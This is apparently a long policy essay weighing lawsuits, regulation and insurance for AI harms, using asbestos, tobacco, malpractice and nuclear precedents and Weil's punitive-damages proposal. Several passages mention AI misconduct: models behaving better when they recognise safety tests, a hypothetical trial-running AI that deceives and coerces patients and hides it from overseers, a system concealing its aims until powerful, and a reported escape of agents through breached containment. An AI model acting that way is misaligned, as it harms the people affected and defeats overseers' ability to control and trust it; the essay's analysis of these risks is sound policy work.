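Some firms may not offer a product at all because a court might wrongly hold them liable. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) includes firms whose designs are already safe enough that an extra precaution would make no difference. After an accident, a court may wrongly decide that such a firm should have taken the precaution. Suppose the firm has a 0.5% chance of a $100 million accident, and the court makes this mistake 30% of the time. The firm then expects to pay $0.15 million. If it would earn only $0.1 million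 from the product, it won't offer the product, even if the product is worth $3 million to society and causes only $0.5 million of expected harm.

This argument works only if the firm earns much less than its product is worth to everyone. A firm that earned the full $3 million would launch despite the risk of a mistaken verdict. The condition probably holds for some AI products, such as a cheap tool that helps other companies find security flaws, but it is less clearly true of a companion chatbot.

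Schwartzstein and Shleifer propose that a regulator should decide before launch whether a design is safe, and that firms with approved designs should then face lower damages or none. They would exempt a firm completely if even an unsafe design, approved by mistake, would do more good than harm. They suggest full exemption might suit vaccines but not aeroplanes. The regulator has to be fairly accurate, or the exemption will protect too many dangerous products.

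Shavell thinks that complying with regulations should not protect a firm from negligence claims, because a court can examine more aspects of the firm's conduct than an inspector can. For AI, this view seems safer at present. Some models may recognise safety tests and behave better during them, so a regulator could easily approve an unsafe one.

### Three kinds of AI harm

The table applies the four considerations to a chatbot that injures a user, a large cyberattack carried out with an AI model, and a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer cannot stop it. Most of the entries are guesses.

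| | Chatbot injury | Large cyberattack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The developer, from its logs and tests (documented in lawsuits) | Developers know the model, and governments may know more about attackers (guess) | Nobody knows much (experts disagree) |
| Can the developer pay? | The largest can (measured, from company accounts), but some start-ups probably can't (guess) | Perhaps not in full (guess) | Not in the worst cases (guess) |
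| Will victims sue? | Some will (the rate is a guess) | Seldom with success (guess) | Unclear (guess) |
| What does it cost to administer? | A dollar or more per dollar that victims receive (estimated for injury claims in general) | A lot, because attacks are hard to trace (guess) | Rules cost money even if nothing ever goes wrong (the amount is a guess) |
| What does theory favour? | Lawsuits, with some minimum rules | Rules, with lawsuits in addition | Rules |

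Lawsuits look best suited to chatbot injuries. The developer knows far more than a regulator about how its chatbot behaves, the victim often has a record of the conversation, and a company as large as Meta can easily pay damages for one injury. Smaller companies may find it harder to pay. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds that providers of AI legal services are often early-stage companies with limited funds, and that many limit their liability in their terms of service.

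Lawsuits are a weak deterrent when few victims sue. In the first example, a firm facing a negligence rule skips the $1 million precaution if victims sue less than half the time. Nobody has measured how often people harmed by chatbots sue. In 1991, Russell Localio and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence in New York hospitals filed a claim. Many patients never learn that anyone was careless. The family of someone who died after long conversations with a chatbot is probably much more likely to sue, but if the rate for less dramatic injuries is close to 2%, lawsuits will do little to prevent them.

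The effect of liability also depends on who ends up paying. Companies often build products on another company's AI model, and suing the model's provider may not make anyone more careful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) uses an economic model in which extra liability for the provider can raise or lower spending on safety. In one case it has no effect, because the provider charges higher fees to the companies that use its AI model.

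For a large cyberattack, the threat of a lawsuit is probably much weaker. Suppose an attack does $20 billion of damage, the developer can pay at most $10 billion, and victims have a 10% chance of tracing the attack to the model and winning. Under strict liability, the developer would treat this as a $1 billion loss, or 5% of the real harm. It would take only precautions that prevent at least twenty times their cost in harm. All three figures are guesses, but lawsuits would still be a weak incentive if the chance of winning were three times as high.

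Loss of control is the hardest case because the regulator may not know more than the developer. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that liability works well when experts disagree about a risk, because nobody has to agree in advance on how much risk is acceptable. That is an advantage, but the developer then decides how much care to take based on its own estimate of the risk. If the developer in the first example believed that all the risks were a tenth of their true size, it would expect the precaution to save it only $0.15 million under strict liability, or $0.2 million under negligence. It would then skip the precaution, even if it could pay in full and victims always sued.

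Shavell considers a similar problem in an extension of the model, where the regulator knows something about the risk that firms do not. A rule helps most when firms underestimate the danger. If they overestimate it, lawsuits alone may make them too careful. AI companies and governments do not know whether companies underestimate or overestimate the danger of loss of control.

The size of the possible harm still favours rules. A developer with $100 billion that risked causing $10 trillion of damage could pay for at most 1% of it, and one with ten times the money could pay for at most 10%, so the threat of lawsuits would give either too little reason to take care. But regulators would still need to know which precautions work, because a rule that required the wrong ones could cost a great deal without making anyone safer.

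## How long do courts take, and does the threat of a lawsuit prevent harm meanwhile?

The economic examples above treat damages as if a firm paid them on the day of the accident. In practice, a product can injure people for decades before anyone pays. The harm has to appear, evidence of its cause has to build up, someone has to sue, a verdict has to survive an appeal, and the industry has to change its practices. Asbestos and tobacco, the two longest American examples, were delayed at different stages.

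| | Asbestos | Tobacco |
|---|---|---|
| Harm appears | 1898–1906 | 1930s |
| Strong evidence of the cause | 1930 | 1950 |
| First suits against manufacturers | 1966 | 1954 |
| First verdict upheld on appeal | 1973 | 2000 |
| Industry practice changes | From the mid-1970s | Mainly from 1998 |

### Asbestos

British factory inspectors described the effects of asbestos dust in 1898, and in 1906 a London doctor told a government committee about a worker it had killed. In 1930, Edward Merewether and Charles Price reported to the British government that about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers they had examined had scarred lungs. American companies knew about the problem too. In 1933, Johns-Manville, the largest of them, settled eleven workers' claims for $30,000, and the workers' lawyer promised to bring no more. Two years later, Sumner Simpson, president of another manufacturer, wrote to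 Manville's lawyer that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are."

Clarence Borel, who had installed insulation in Texas since 1936, sued the manufacturers in 1969 and died the following year. A jury found in his favour in 1971, and a federal appeal court upheld the verdict in *Borel v. Fibreboard* in 1973. The court held that a manufacturer must know what an expert would know about its product, test it, and warn the people who use it.

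Borel's lawsuit took four years, but most of the delay came before anyone sued a manufacturer, because asbestos diseases usually take decades to develop and the companies kept quiet about what they knew.

Many more people filed asbestos claims after *Borel*. *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005), a study for the research institute RAND, counts about 730,000 claimants by the end of 2002 and more than $70 billion in spending by businesses and insurers. Claimants received about 42 cents of each dollar, defence costs took 31 cents, and the claimants' own lawyers and related expenses took 27. Claimants therefore received roughly $40,000 each on average, and for every dollar they received, $1.38 went to costs.

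Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and by mid-2004 at least 73 companies facing many asbestos claims had done the same. The trusts that took over their debts pay only a fraction of what each claim is supposed to be worth. As a result, people who fell ill later often got less than people who fell ill earlier, even if they were sicker.

American asbestos use peaked in 1973 and had fallen by more than half by 1980. *Borel* probably contributed, but federal limits on workplace dust arrived at about the same time, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects. The surge of claims in the 1990s doesn't show that the ruling failed to deter, since most of those claimants had breathed the dust before 1973. Carroll and colleagues see a different threat to deterrence. As asbestos manufacturers went bankrupt, lawyers sued companies in industries like food and textiles that were less clearly to blame.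 Executives who think lawsuits have little to do with their own behaviour have no reason to change it.

Regulators were hardly faster. The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products and issued it in 1989. Two years later, the appeals court that had decided *Borel* struck down most of the ban because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome option. Congress removed that requirement in 2016. In 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the last type of asbestos still imported, but gave some factories up to twelve years to stop using it. Industry challenged that rule too, and in 2025 the agency said it would reconsider the ban, then dropped that plan within weeks.

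Britain issued rules on asbestos dust in 1931, a year after Merewether and Price's report. The rules covered only part of the industry and inspectors enforced them weakly, but they came 35 years before the first American insulation worker sued a manufacturer.

### Tobacco

Smokers began suing tobacco companies in 1954, only four years after large studies in Britain and the United States linked smoking to lung cancer. They lost for more than forty years. At first, courts held that the companies could not have foreseen the danger. Once the danger was public, jurors tended to blame smokers for ignoring it. The companies also fought every motion, and a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds wrote in a 1988 memo that they won by making the other side spend all its money.

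Among early lawsuits by smokers, Rose Cipollone's came closest to making a tobacco company pay damages. She sued in 1983 and died the next year. A jury awarded her husband $400,000 in 1988, but an appeals court overturned the award. In 1992 the Supreme Court let some of the claims continue, but by then the family had had enough and dropped the case. Florida's Supreme Court reinstated Grady Carter's 1996 verdict in 2000, and he is usually described as the first smoker to collect damages from a tobacco company for his illness.

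The tobacco industry changed its practices before Carter was paid. Internal documents leaked in 1994, and Mississippi sued that year for the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies' best defence, that smokers had chosen to smoke, did not work against a state. Other states followed, and in November 1998, four and a half years after Mississippi sued, the main manufacturers agreed to pay 46 of them about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop advertising with billboards and cartoon characters.

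Even so, the share of American adults who smoked had already fallen from 42% in 1965 to 24% in 1998, mostly for reasons other than damages. Regulation was slow here too. The FDA tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that it lacked the authority, and Congress didn't grant it until 2009.

### How long a lawsuit takes now

Most federal lawsuits end quickly. In the year to June 2026, the median civil case ended 6.9 months after filing, according to U.S. Courts' *Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026). But that figure covers cases from contract disputes to prisoners' petitions, and most of them end without a trial. For the few that are tried, the median wait was 33.7 months, and an appeal can easily add another year.

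The wait depends heavily on where the claimant sues. The median wait for trial is 29.9 months in the federal court for Northern California, which includes San Francisco, and 73.3 months in the federal court for Eastern California, which includes Sacramento. If Ruth Calder sued in Eastern California and waited that long, she would be 77 before a jury heard her case. These figures don't include state courts.

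Large groups of claims take longer. U.S. Courts counts 125,478 civil cases that had been pending for more than three years, 26% of the total. The share was 6.5% in Central California and 43.6% in Minnesota, up from 2.2% in Minnesota a year earlier. The Minnesota court had received about twice its usual number of cases three years before, probably because of thousands of claims over a surgical warming blanket, and most of those claims were apparently still pending.

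Some of the cases described earlier have also taken years. The federal courts grouped the social media claims in October 2022, and the first trial in that group began 46 months later. They grouped the Zantac claims in February 2020, and the appeal was still pending more than six years later.

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, calls this the "temporal failure of tort." By OpenAI's estimates, ChatGPT users send about 2 million messages a week that show signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, they would send about 290 million in the median time it takes a federal case to reach trial. These figures don't show how many of those users ChatGPT made worse. But if even a small fraction of the messages involve harm, a court ruling after three years would address very little of it. Hilbert, who has testified as an expert in lawsuits over social media and AI, concludes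 that the most serious risks need a regulator with preventive powers that litigation cannot supply.

### The pace of AI

OpenAI kept GPT-4o, the model at issue in the coordinated California cases, in ChatGPT for 21 months from May 2024. That is about a year shorter than the median wait for a federal trial.

Capabilities also change a great deal during a lawsuit. The testing organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly software. A three-year lawsuit leaves room for ten doublings:

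36 / 3.6 = 10, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024

The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours. Ten doublings would multiply that by 1,024, to nearly 14 years of full-time work. This is an extrapolation, and small changes in the doubling time would change it a lot. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran an analysis of METR's data with more uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a 10% change either way would give between nine and eleven doublings, which would multiply the horizon by about 550 to 2,200.

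Doublings can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026) writes in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The tests may also overstate what the models can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares projections based on METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the projected task lengths are 33 and 41 times what the companies' models manage on real work. A constant gap would not affect the number of doublings, but Naam argues that the gap is growing. If real-world task length doubled only every 7.2 months, it would double five times during a three-year lawsuit, a 32-fold increase.

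These numbers don't measure risk. Calder's injury came from a task that would take a person a minute, and a model with a horizon of years might handle that task better. The comparison does show which parts of a judgment will go out of date. An expert's estimate of how often one agent drops a dose change will be obsolete by the time of the appeal. A ruling that agents must confirm changes to medication could still apply to much more capable models, just as the duty to warn in *Borel* still applied after the asbestos insulation in that case went out of use.

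### Do people take more care when they expect a lawsuit?

Defenders of liability reasonably reply that it starts to prevent harm as soon as a company expects to be sued. If a developer adds the confirmation step this year because it fears a verdict in 2030, the slowness of the courts has not caused any injuries.

Medicine offers the best test, because American states changed their malpractice laws at different times and hospitals kept records throughout. Between 2003 and 2005, five states capped the damages patients could win for pain and suffering. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black compared hospitals in those states with hospitals in states that had no caps throughout the study. After the caps, preventable mishaps such as infections and objects left inside patients gradually rose by roughly 15% relative to the other states. This suggests that the threat of larger damages had been keeping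 patients safer.

Other researchers have found less evidence that the threat of a lawsuit improves care. Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena, using hospital data from 1979 to 2005, detected no decline in quality after states capped damages. They did find that care improved where states began judging doctors by a national standard instead of local custom, at least where local practice had lagged behind. Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied the American military, where active-duty patients treated at military hospitals cannot sue. Those patients received about 5% less inpatient care than patients who could sue, with no measurable harm to their health. In 2020, Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies and reported that most found no link between the risk of being sued and the quality of care.

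These results conflict less than they seem to, because many of the studies measured deaths, which reflect carelessness only roughly, while Zabinski and Black counted mishaps that hospitals can directly prevent. Frakes and Jena's results suggest that what the law demands may matter more than how much it makes people pay. Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod similarly found in American birth records that complications fell when states made each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault, and rose when states capped damages. The fall in complications is a reason for some caution about Nguyen and colleagues' proposal to make any careless company pay all the damages for harm from AI.

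Doctors may also be less sensitive to liability than AI companies. Insurance pays nearly all malpractice damages, and a doctor's premium often depends more on specialty and location than on personal record. A developer that pays its own damages has more to lose. On the other hand, malpractice law is old, so hospitals know fairly well what courts will expect of them.

The threat of lawsuits can also discourage useful products, as happened after jaw implants failed in the 1980s. A small company called Vitek made the implants partly from Teflon, and when they broke up inside patients, Vitek went bankrupt. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon per implant. DuPont won nearly all of the cases, but its defence cost tens of millions of dollars, and it stopped selling to makers of permanent implants, as did other suppliers. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that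 patents for implants then fell by about a third relative to patents for other medical devices. In 1998, Congress protected suppliers from most such suits.

But Galasso and Luo found the opposite in a study of malpractice law. When states limited doctors' liability, inventors patented fewer medical devices, presumably because doctors had less reason to buy equipment that reduced their risk of being sued. An earlier study by Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore may explain both results. It found that American manufacturers tended to spend more on new products when liability costs were moderate and less when they were very high. None of this research shows whether the abandoned implants would have been safe, because it measured patents and spending, not injuries.

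### What AI companies did after the first suits

There is no comparable study of AI, but companies have changed their products before any verdict. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT about a week after Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025, and launched them less than a month later. Character Technologies announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a year after the *Garcia* complaint and before the case settled.

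It is hard to say how much of this the lawsuits caused. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots that September, California had just passed a law on them, and the bad publicity alone might have been enough to bring it about. But the suits generated some of that publicity and probably contributed to the law.

The child-safety benchmark scores that Hilbert cites partly support the same conclusion. On tests for emotional grooming and manipulation, GPT-4o scored 8%, and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025 with several suits pending, scored 90%. Three months later, GPT-5.4 scored 77%. Grok 4, from another developer, scored 0%. The developers face much the same American law but their models' scores differ widely, so the threat of a lawsuit does not affect them all equally.

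### When the threat does not work

One explanation is that nobody yet knows what the law requires. No appeal court has decided whether a chatbot is a product, and developers cannot tell which precautions would satisfy a jury. A developer may respond by taking excessive precautions, as DuPont did, or it may decide that it could lose in court whatever it does and spend nothing on precautions. The first lawsuits are therefore important beyond the damages at stake, but only if they end in rulings that clarify the law, and most of them settle.

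The people who make decisions may also have left or died before a court holds their company liable. Sumner Simpson died in 1953, twenty years before the *Borel* decision. AI companies will not wait that long for their first judgments, but an executive whose pay depends on this year's growth can sensibly ignore a verdict five years away. Shareholders would have to correct this, and they can do so only if they know about the risk.

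Delay makes damages cheaper even for a company that plans ahead. In the earlier negligence example, a $1 million precaution saved the firm $2 million in expected damages. If the firm would pay those damages only after seven years and discounts the future at 10% a year, the saving is worth $1.03 million today, barely more than the precaution costs. At 20%, not an unusual return for start-up investors to demand, the saving is worth $0.56 million and the firm skips the precaution. Courts often add interest to an award, but usually at a rate much lower than 20%.

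Competition makes this worse. If a developer holds back a model for three more months of testing, the frontier may advance by most of a doubling. In principle, liability should offset that disadvantage, because a rival that skips the tests risks the same damages. But liability won't deter the rival if the gain from being first is much larger than any likely award, or if the rival has too little money to be worth suing. Hilbert quotes a concern Anthropic raised in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally, that one developer would pause for safety while others "moved forward."

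### Orders before trial

Courts can act much faster when a claimant asks for an order instead of money. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes without hearing from the other side. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can then grant a preliminary injunction that lasts until trial. The claimant has to show that she will probably win, that she is likely to suffer harm money cannot repair, and that an order is fair to the other side and in the public interest.

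On July 30, 2018, several states sued to stop the publication of computer files for 3D-printed guns, which the federal government had agreed to allow from August 1. A judge in Seattle blocked publication the next day and granted a preliminary injunction four weeks later. But the publisher had put some of the files online a few days early, and people had already downloaded them. The states also had an unusually easy case to prepare, because they were challenging a government decision, the date was public, and everybody knew what the files contained.

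Someone who fears an AI system usually knows much less. She has to persuade the judge before discovery, when only the company has the test results and incident reports. A judge can order the company to hand over some documents early, but only if the claimant has enough evidence to explain what she is looking for. Calder could have shown a judge her reminder and her pharmacy order, but she had no reason to look at either before her bleed.

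## Can courts deal with harm that is irreversible or too large to pay for?

If Ruth Calder had died of the bleed, no court could have undone the harm, but the developer could still have paid for it. Courts routinely put a value on deaths, though they tend to set it too low. Damages for a death mostly replace what the family lost and leave out what the life was worth to the person who lost it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, calls this a "weird quirk" that the law should fix. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. A developer that expects to pay less than that per death will take too little care, but it still has a reason to take some.

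Other harms are too large for any company to pay for. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) uses the estimated $16 trillion that Covid-19 cost the United States to suggest what an AI catastrophe might cost. Weil thinks insurance policies stop at about $10 billion, which would cover 1,000 deaths at $10 million each.

In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets can choose among three safety programmes to reduce the risk of a $200 billion catastrophe.

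| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to everyone | Expected loss to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2bn | $50m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1bn | $25m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $200m | $5m |

The comprehensive programme is best for society. Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic one, because its cost and expected loss total only $60 million. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives a stronger incentive, since a careful developer owes nothing. This holds if the court accepts the advanced programme as reasonable care, because the developer will spend $50 million on it to avoid the $60 million. But if the court correctly requires the comprehensive programme, compliance would cost $200 million, so the developer would still choose the basic one.

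A developer that has caused more harm than it can pay for may become even more reckless. It has little left to lose while the lawsuits continue, and a risky new model might earn enough to save it. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make directors and officers personally liable for a catastrophe if they had not hired independent investigators to look for the risk. Directors and officers couldn't pay for a pandemic either, but they might be more careful if their own money were at stake.

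After human extinction, no one could sue and no court could hear a case. A lesser catastrophe could have the same effect if it stopped the legal system from working. Courts can reduce such risks only by imposing liability for a smaller harm that comes first, or by ordering the dangerous conduct to stop in time.

### Damages for a near miss

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) argues for strict liability for training and deploying dangerous AI systems, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages when a system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The proposal relies on these smaller harms to reduce the risk of catastrophic ones.

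He prefers strict liability because negligence only requires developers to take already established precautions. No one yet knows how to make an arbitrarily capable model safe, so he wants developers to have a reason to invent new precautions or wait until better ones exist. Courts could impose strict liability by treating advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. Legislatures could act sooner. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable and let victims sue up to six years after discovering an injury.

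The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI Caused Harms* objects that strict liability would make customers pay twice for the same cover, through higher prices, because many victims already have their own insurance. Ramakrishnan worries that developers would hold back useful models, because they would be liable for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit. Weil would rather subsidise the benefits directly than let developers impose risks on other people without paying for them.

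The punitive damages are the most original part of the proposal. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its human overseers. A hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each. A system willing to do this might have waited until it could do something far worse. If the jury finds that deploying it carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $2 billion. Divided among the hundred patients, that would give each $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation.

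Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the general formula for one claimant's share, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to pay for. CP is the claimant's loss, and CT is the total expected loss that courts could compensate. EP measures how much precautions against the claimant's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10%. EA is the average EP across all the injuries that courts could compensate.

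Suppose the trial system deceives one patient and miscalculates another's dose, and both suffer equal losses. If EP is 1 for the deception and 0.2 for the miscalculation, the average is 0.6. If N is $1 billion, the deceived patient would receive about $833 million and the other about $167 million. These are absurd sums for two injuries, but they would give developers much more reason to prevent deception than miscalculation.

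### How large the award must be

Consider a model with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $100 trillion loss. The expected loss is

$100 trillion / 100,000 = $1 billion

Suppose that releasing the model also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $10 million harm that reaches court. The developer will face punitive damages only one time in a hundred, so for it to take the whole $1 billion into account, the award must be

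$1 billion × 100 = $100 billion

Weil's formula gives this answer only if CT is the loss that the developer should have expected at release, which is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. He defines it that way, but then says that estimating it means adding up the harm the system has actually done. That would make CT $10 million and the award $1 billion, and the developer would take only 1% of the catastrophic risk into account. His clinical trial example has the same problem, because an award of $2 billion is enough only if such a lawsuit was certain to happen.

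The award therefore has to grow as warnings become rarer, and it soon exceeds what the developer owns. The table shows this for a developer with $50 billion.

| Chance of a near miss that reaches court | Award needed | Amount the developer can pay | Punishment it expects at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $10bn | $10bn | $1bn |
| 1 in 100 | $100bn | $50bn | $500m |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1tn | $50bn | $50m |

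Such a developer could also profit by preventing only the small harms. If it cut the chance of a near miss from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 without making a catastrophe less likely, its expected punishment would fall by nine-tenths. Weil replies that the award depends on the catastrophic risk, so a developer gains little from preventing only the small harms. This holds for a developer that can always pay, but Weil concedes that even that developer would escape punishment if it eliminated the small harms completely.

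Weil also accepts, including in a blog post for LawAI, that his scheme fails if warnings are unlikely. A system that concealed its aims until it was powerful might give no warning. He doubts this is likely, and the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is some evidence for his view. He notes that the escape resulted from weakened safeguards and breached containment, the same failures that the gravest scenarios would involve. But his scheme also needs a victim who wants to sue, and companies that do business with a developer may prefer to settle quietly.

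### Can a jury estimate the risk?

A jury would have to estimate N. Weil suggests that evaluators list the routes to catastrophe they can think of, then test whether the model could follow each one and estimate how likely it is to do so. They would add up the expected harm from these routes. The total would be a minimum because they will have missed some routes. The jury would then ask what a reasonable developer should have estimated at the time of release.

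Experts could easily disagree about the chance of catastrophe by a factor of ten thousand. In the example above, a jury that believed the chance was 1 in 1,000 would have to award $10 trillion, while one that believed it was 1 in 10 million would award $1 billion. Weil replies that every AI policy depends on an estimate like this, including a regulator's decision about how strict to be. A jury at least makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed. That is a fair answer to people who prefer regulation because they think it avoids guesswork. But a regulator can require a sensible precaution without deciding whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million, whereas a jury has to choose a figure to calculate damages.

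Weil also argues in the AXRP interview that juries don't need to be accurate as long as they are unbiased, because developers respond to the average award. The limit on what a developer can pay undermines this argument. Suppose the right award is $50 billion, and half of juries would award $5 billion and half $95 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $50 billion would pay only $27.5 billion on average, because it couldn't pay the $95 billion awards in full.

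The law is a more immediate obstacle. American courts generally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, which claimants could seldom prove here. State courts or legislatures could drop that requirement, but they cannot override the constitutional limit on the award's size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The $100 billion award is 10,000 times the $10 million compensation. If a court limited it to nine times, or $90 million, the developer would expect to pay $900,000 in punitive damages for imposing a $1 billion risk.

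Weil says some precedents allow higher multiples, and one comes close to his idea. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm if it had succeeded. But in 2007 the Court explained that this potential harm meant harm to the claimant, and that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Almost everyone an AI catastrophe would kill is outside the lawsuit. A penalty payable to the state might avoid this problem, but it would be closer to regulation than to tort.

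### Insurers as inspectors

Compulsory insurance would make developers pay for risk when they release a model instead of after a verdict. A developer that could not find affordable coverage could not deploy its model unless its investors put up the money themselves. Weil prefers this to letting developers hire their own safety auditors, because an insurer that approves a dangerous model stands to lose its own money. Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on billions of products, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who needed to know which electrical equipment could start fires.

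Insurance can also make accidents more likely, because an insured company bears less of their cost. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when an insurer's inspections and prices outweigh that effect. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that insures AI, but he takes the failures of insurance seriously. Insurance against rare, severe pollution such as oil spills seems to have reduced accidents, while insurance against frequent minor pollution has sometimes increased them.

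Trout finds that insurers do best with a few large policies, because a detailed inspection is then worth its cost. They also do better when they specialise in one industry, are owned by their customers, and do safety research that competitors cannot copy. Clear, strict liability helps too, because under negligence an insurer may find it cheaper to help a client avoid blame than avoid accidents. Insurers struggle with deliberate misuse, and with diseases like asbestosis that appear decades after the policy was written.

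These conditions suggest a narrow requirement. Trout would require only the few frontier developers to buy insurance, with each covered for about $2 billion or more against catastrophes alone. The policies could not exclude biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, and a developer could not use an insurer that it owned. A broad requirement of around $100 million for every AI company would do much less, since insurers would compete on price and wait to learn about the risk from accidents.

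Weil and Trout disagree about what the insurance is for. Weil wants it mainly because developers cannot pay for the largest harms. Trout doubts that this is the main problem, because another $20 billion of coverage is small compared with the assets of companies like Google and Microsoft. He thinks developers neglect catastrophic risk mostly because they are racing one another and their founders are overconfident. An insurer could restrain them because it gains nothing from winning the race.

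Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that insurance probably won't work without liability. An insurer has little reason to inspect a developer that would owe nothing after an accident.

### Will anyone sell the cover?

Other insurers are excluding AI risks from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Trout reports that other insurers are writing AI exclusions too, and that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that this retreat could weaken the pressure on businesses to adopt good safety practices. Munich Re, however, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and underwriters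 at Lloyd's of London cover losses from chatbot errors. Insurance for small AI harms is thus becoming a separate line of business, though catastrophes remain largely uninsured.

If the law forced insurers to cover catastrophes, Trout expects they might charge more than 10% of the coverage each year, which is over $200 million for a $2 billion policy. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) instead proposes a tool from hurricane insurance. Investors would put money into a fund and receive a high return, but lose the money if a defined AI disaster happened. Weil and Reti, who runs a start-up that measures AI risk, estimate that five developers each paying $10 million a year could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million. Even $500 million is about 0.003% of what Covid-19 cost the United States.

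The premium is also a poor guide to the worst risks. An insurer that could pay at most $10 billion has no more reason than the developer to care whether a disaster causes $1 trillion or $10 trillion in harm. Weil acknowledges this and would make insurers publish their risk assessments and hold them accountable for false ones. He also expects that better security and closer monitoring of AI agents, which prevent ordinary losses, would make catastrophes less likely.

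### What nuclear power shows

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear power combines compulsory insurance, a shared fund and a limit on liability. Each nuclear site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With some 95 reactors, that brings the total to about $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay the remaining victims.

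The insurance has apparently made nuclear plants safer. Trout describes a specialist insurer that employs engineers, regularly inspects plants and charges riskier ones more. But federal regulators also inspect the plants, so it is hard to tell how much the insurer adds. The shared fund is also untested. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost insurers roughly $70 million, well within the private cover.

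In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) think a similar limit on liability could persuade AI developers to accept strict safety documentation, but note that it would not reduce the damage itself. Weil objects that the limit suits nuclear power because engineers know how to make a reactor safe and regulators can require it. Since nobody knows how to do this for AI, he wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes so that they keep looking for ways to prevent them.

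The Fukushima disaster shows how little unlimited liability can achieve on its own. Japanese law set no limit on what the plant's owner owed after the 2011 meltdowns. In 2016 the government put the total cost at about $190 billion, far more than the owner could pay, and the state had to rescue the company. Its shareholders lost most of their money, which a limit like the American one might have spared them. But the risk of such losses had not led the company to build a high enough sea wall.

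The shared fund may be the more useful precedent. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe caused by any one of them. Each would then have a reason to share safety techniques with its competitors and object to their recklessness. But the fund would be smaller than it looks, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, and Reti and Weil expect a serious AI disaster to lower share prices across AI companies, so the others would have less money when they had to pay.

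Only governments have enough money to cover losses too large for any fund. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism, up to a total of $100 billion a year. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government also insure AI catastrophes, charge developers fees that reflect their risk, and spend the money on safety research. The fee for extinction risk would in effect be a tax, because no one would survive to be compensated.

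### Can a court act first?

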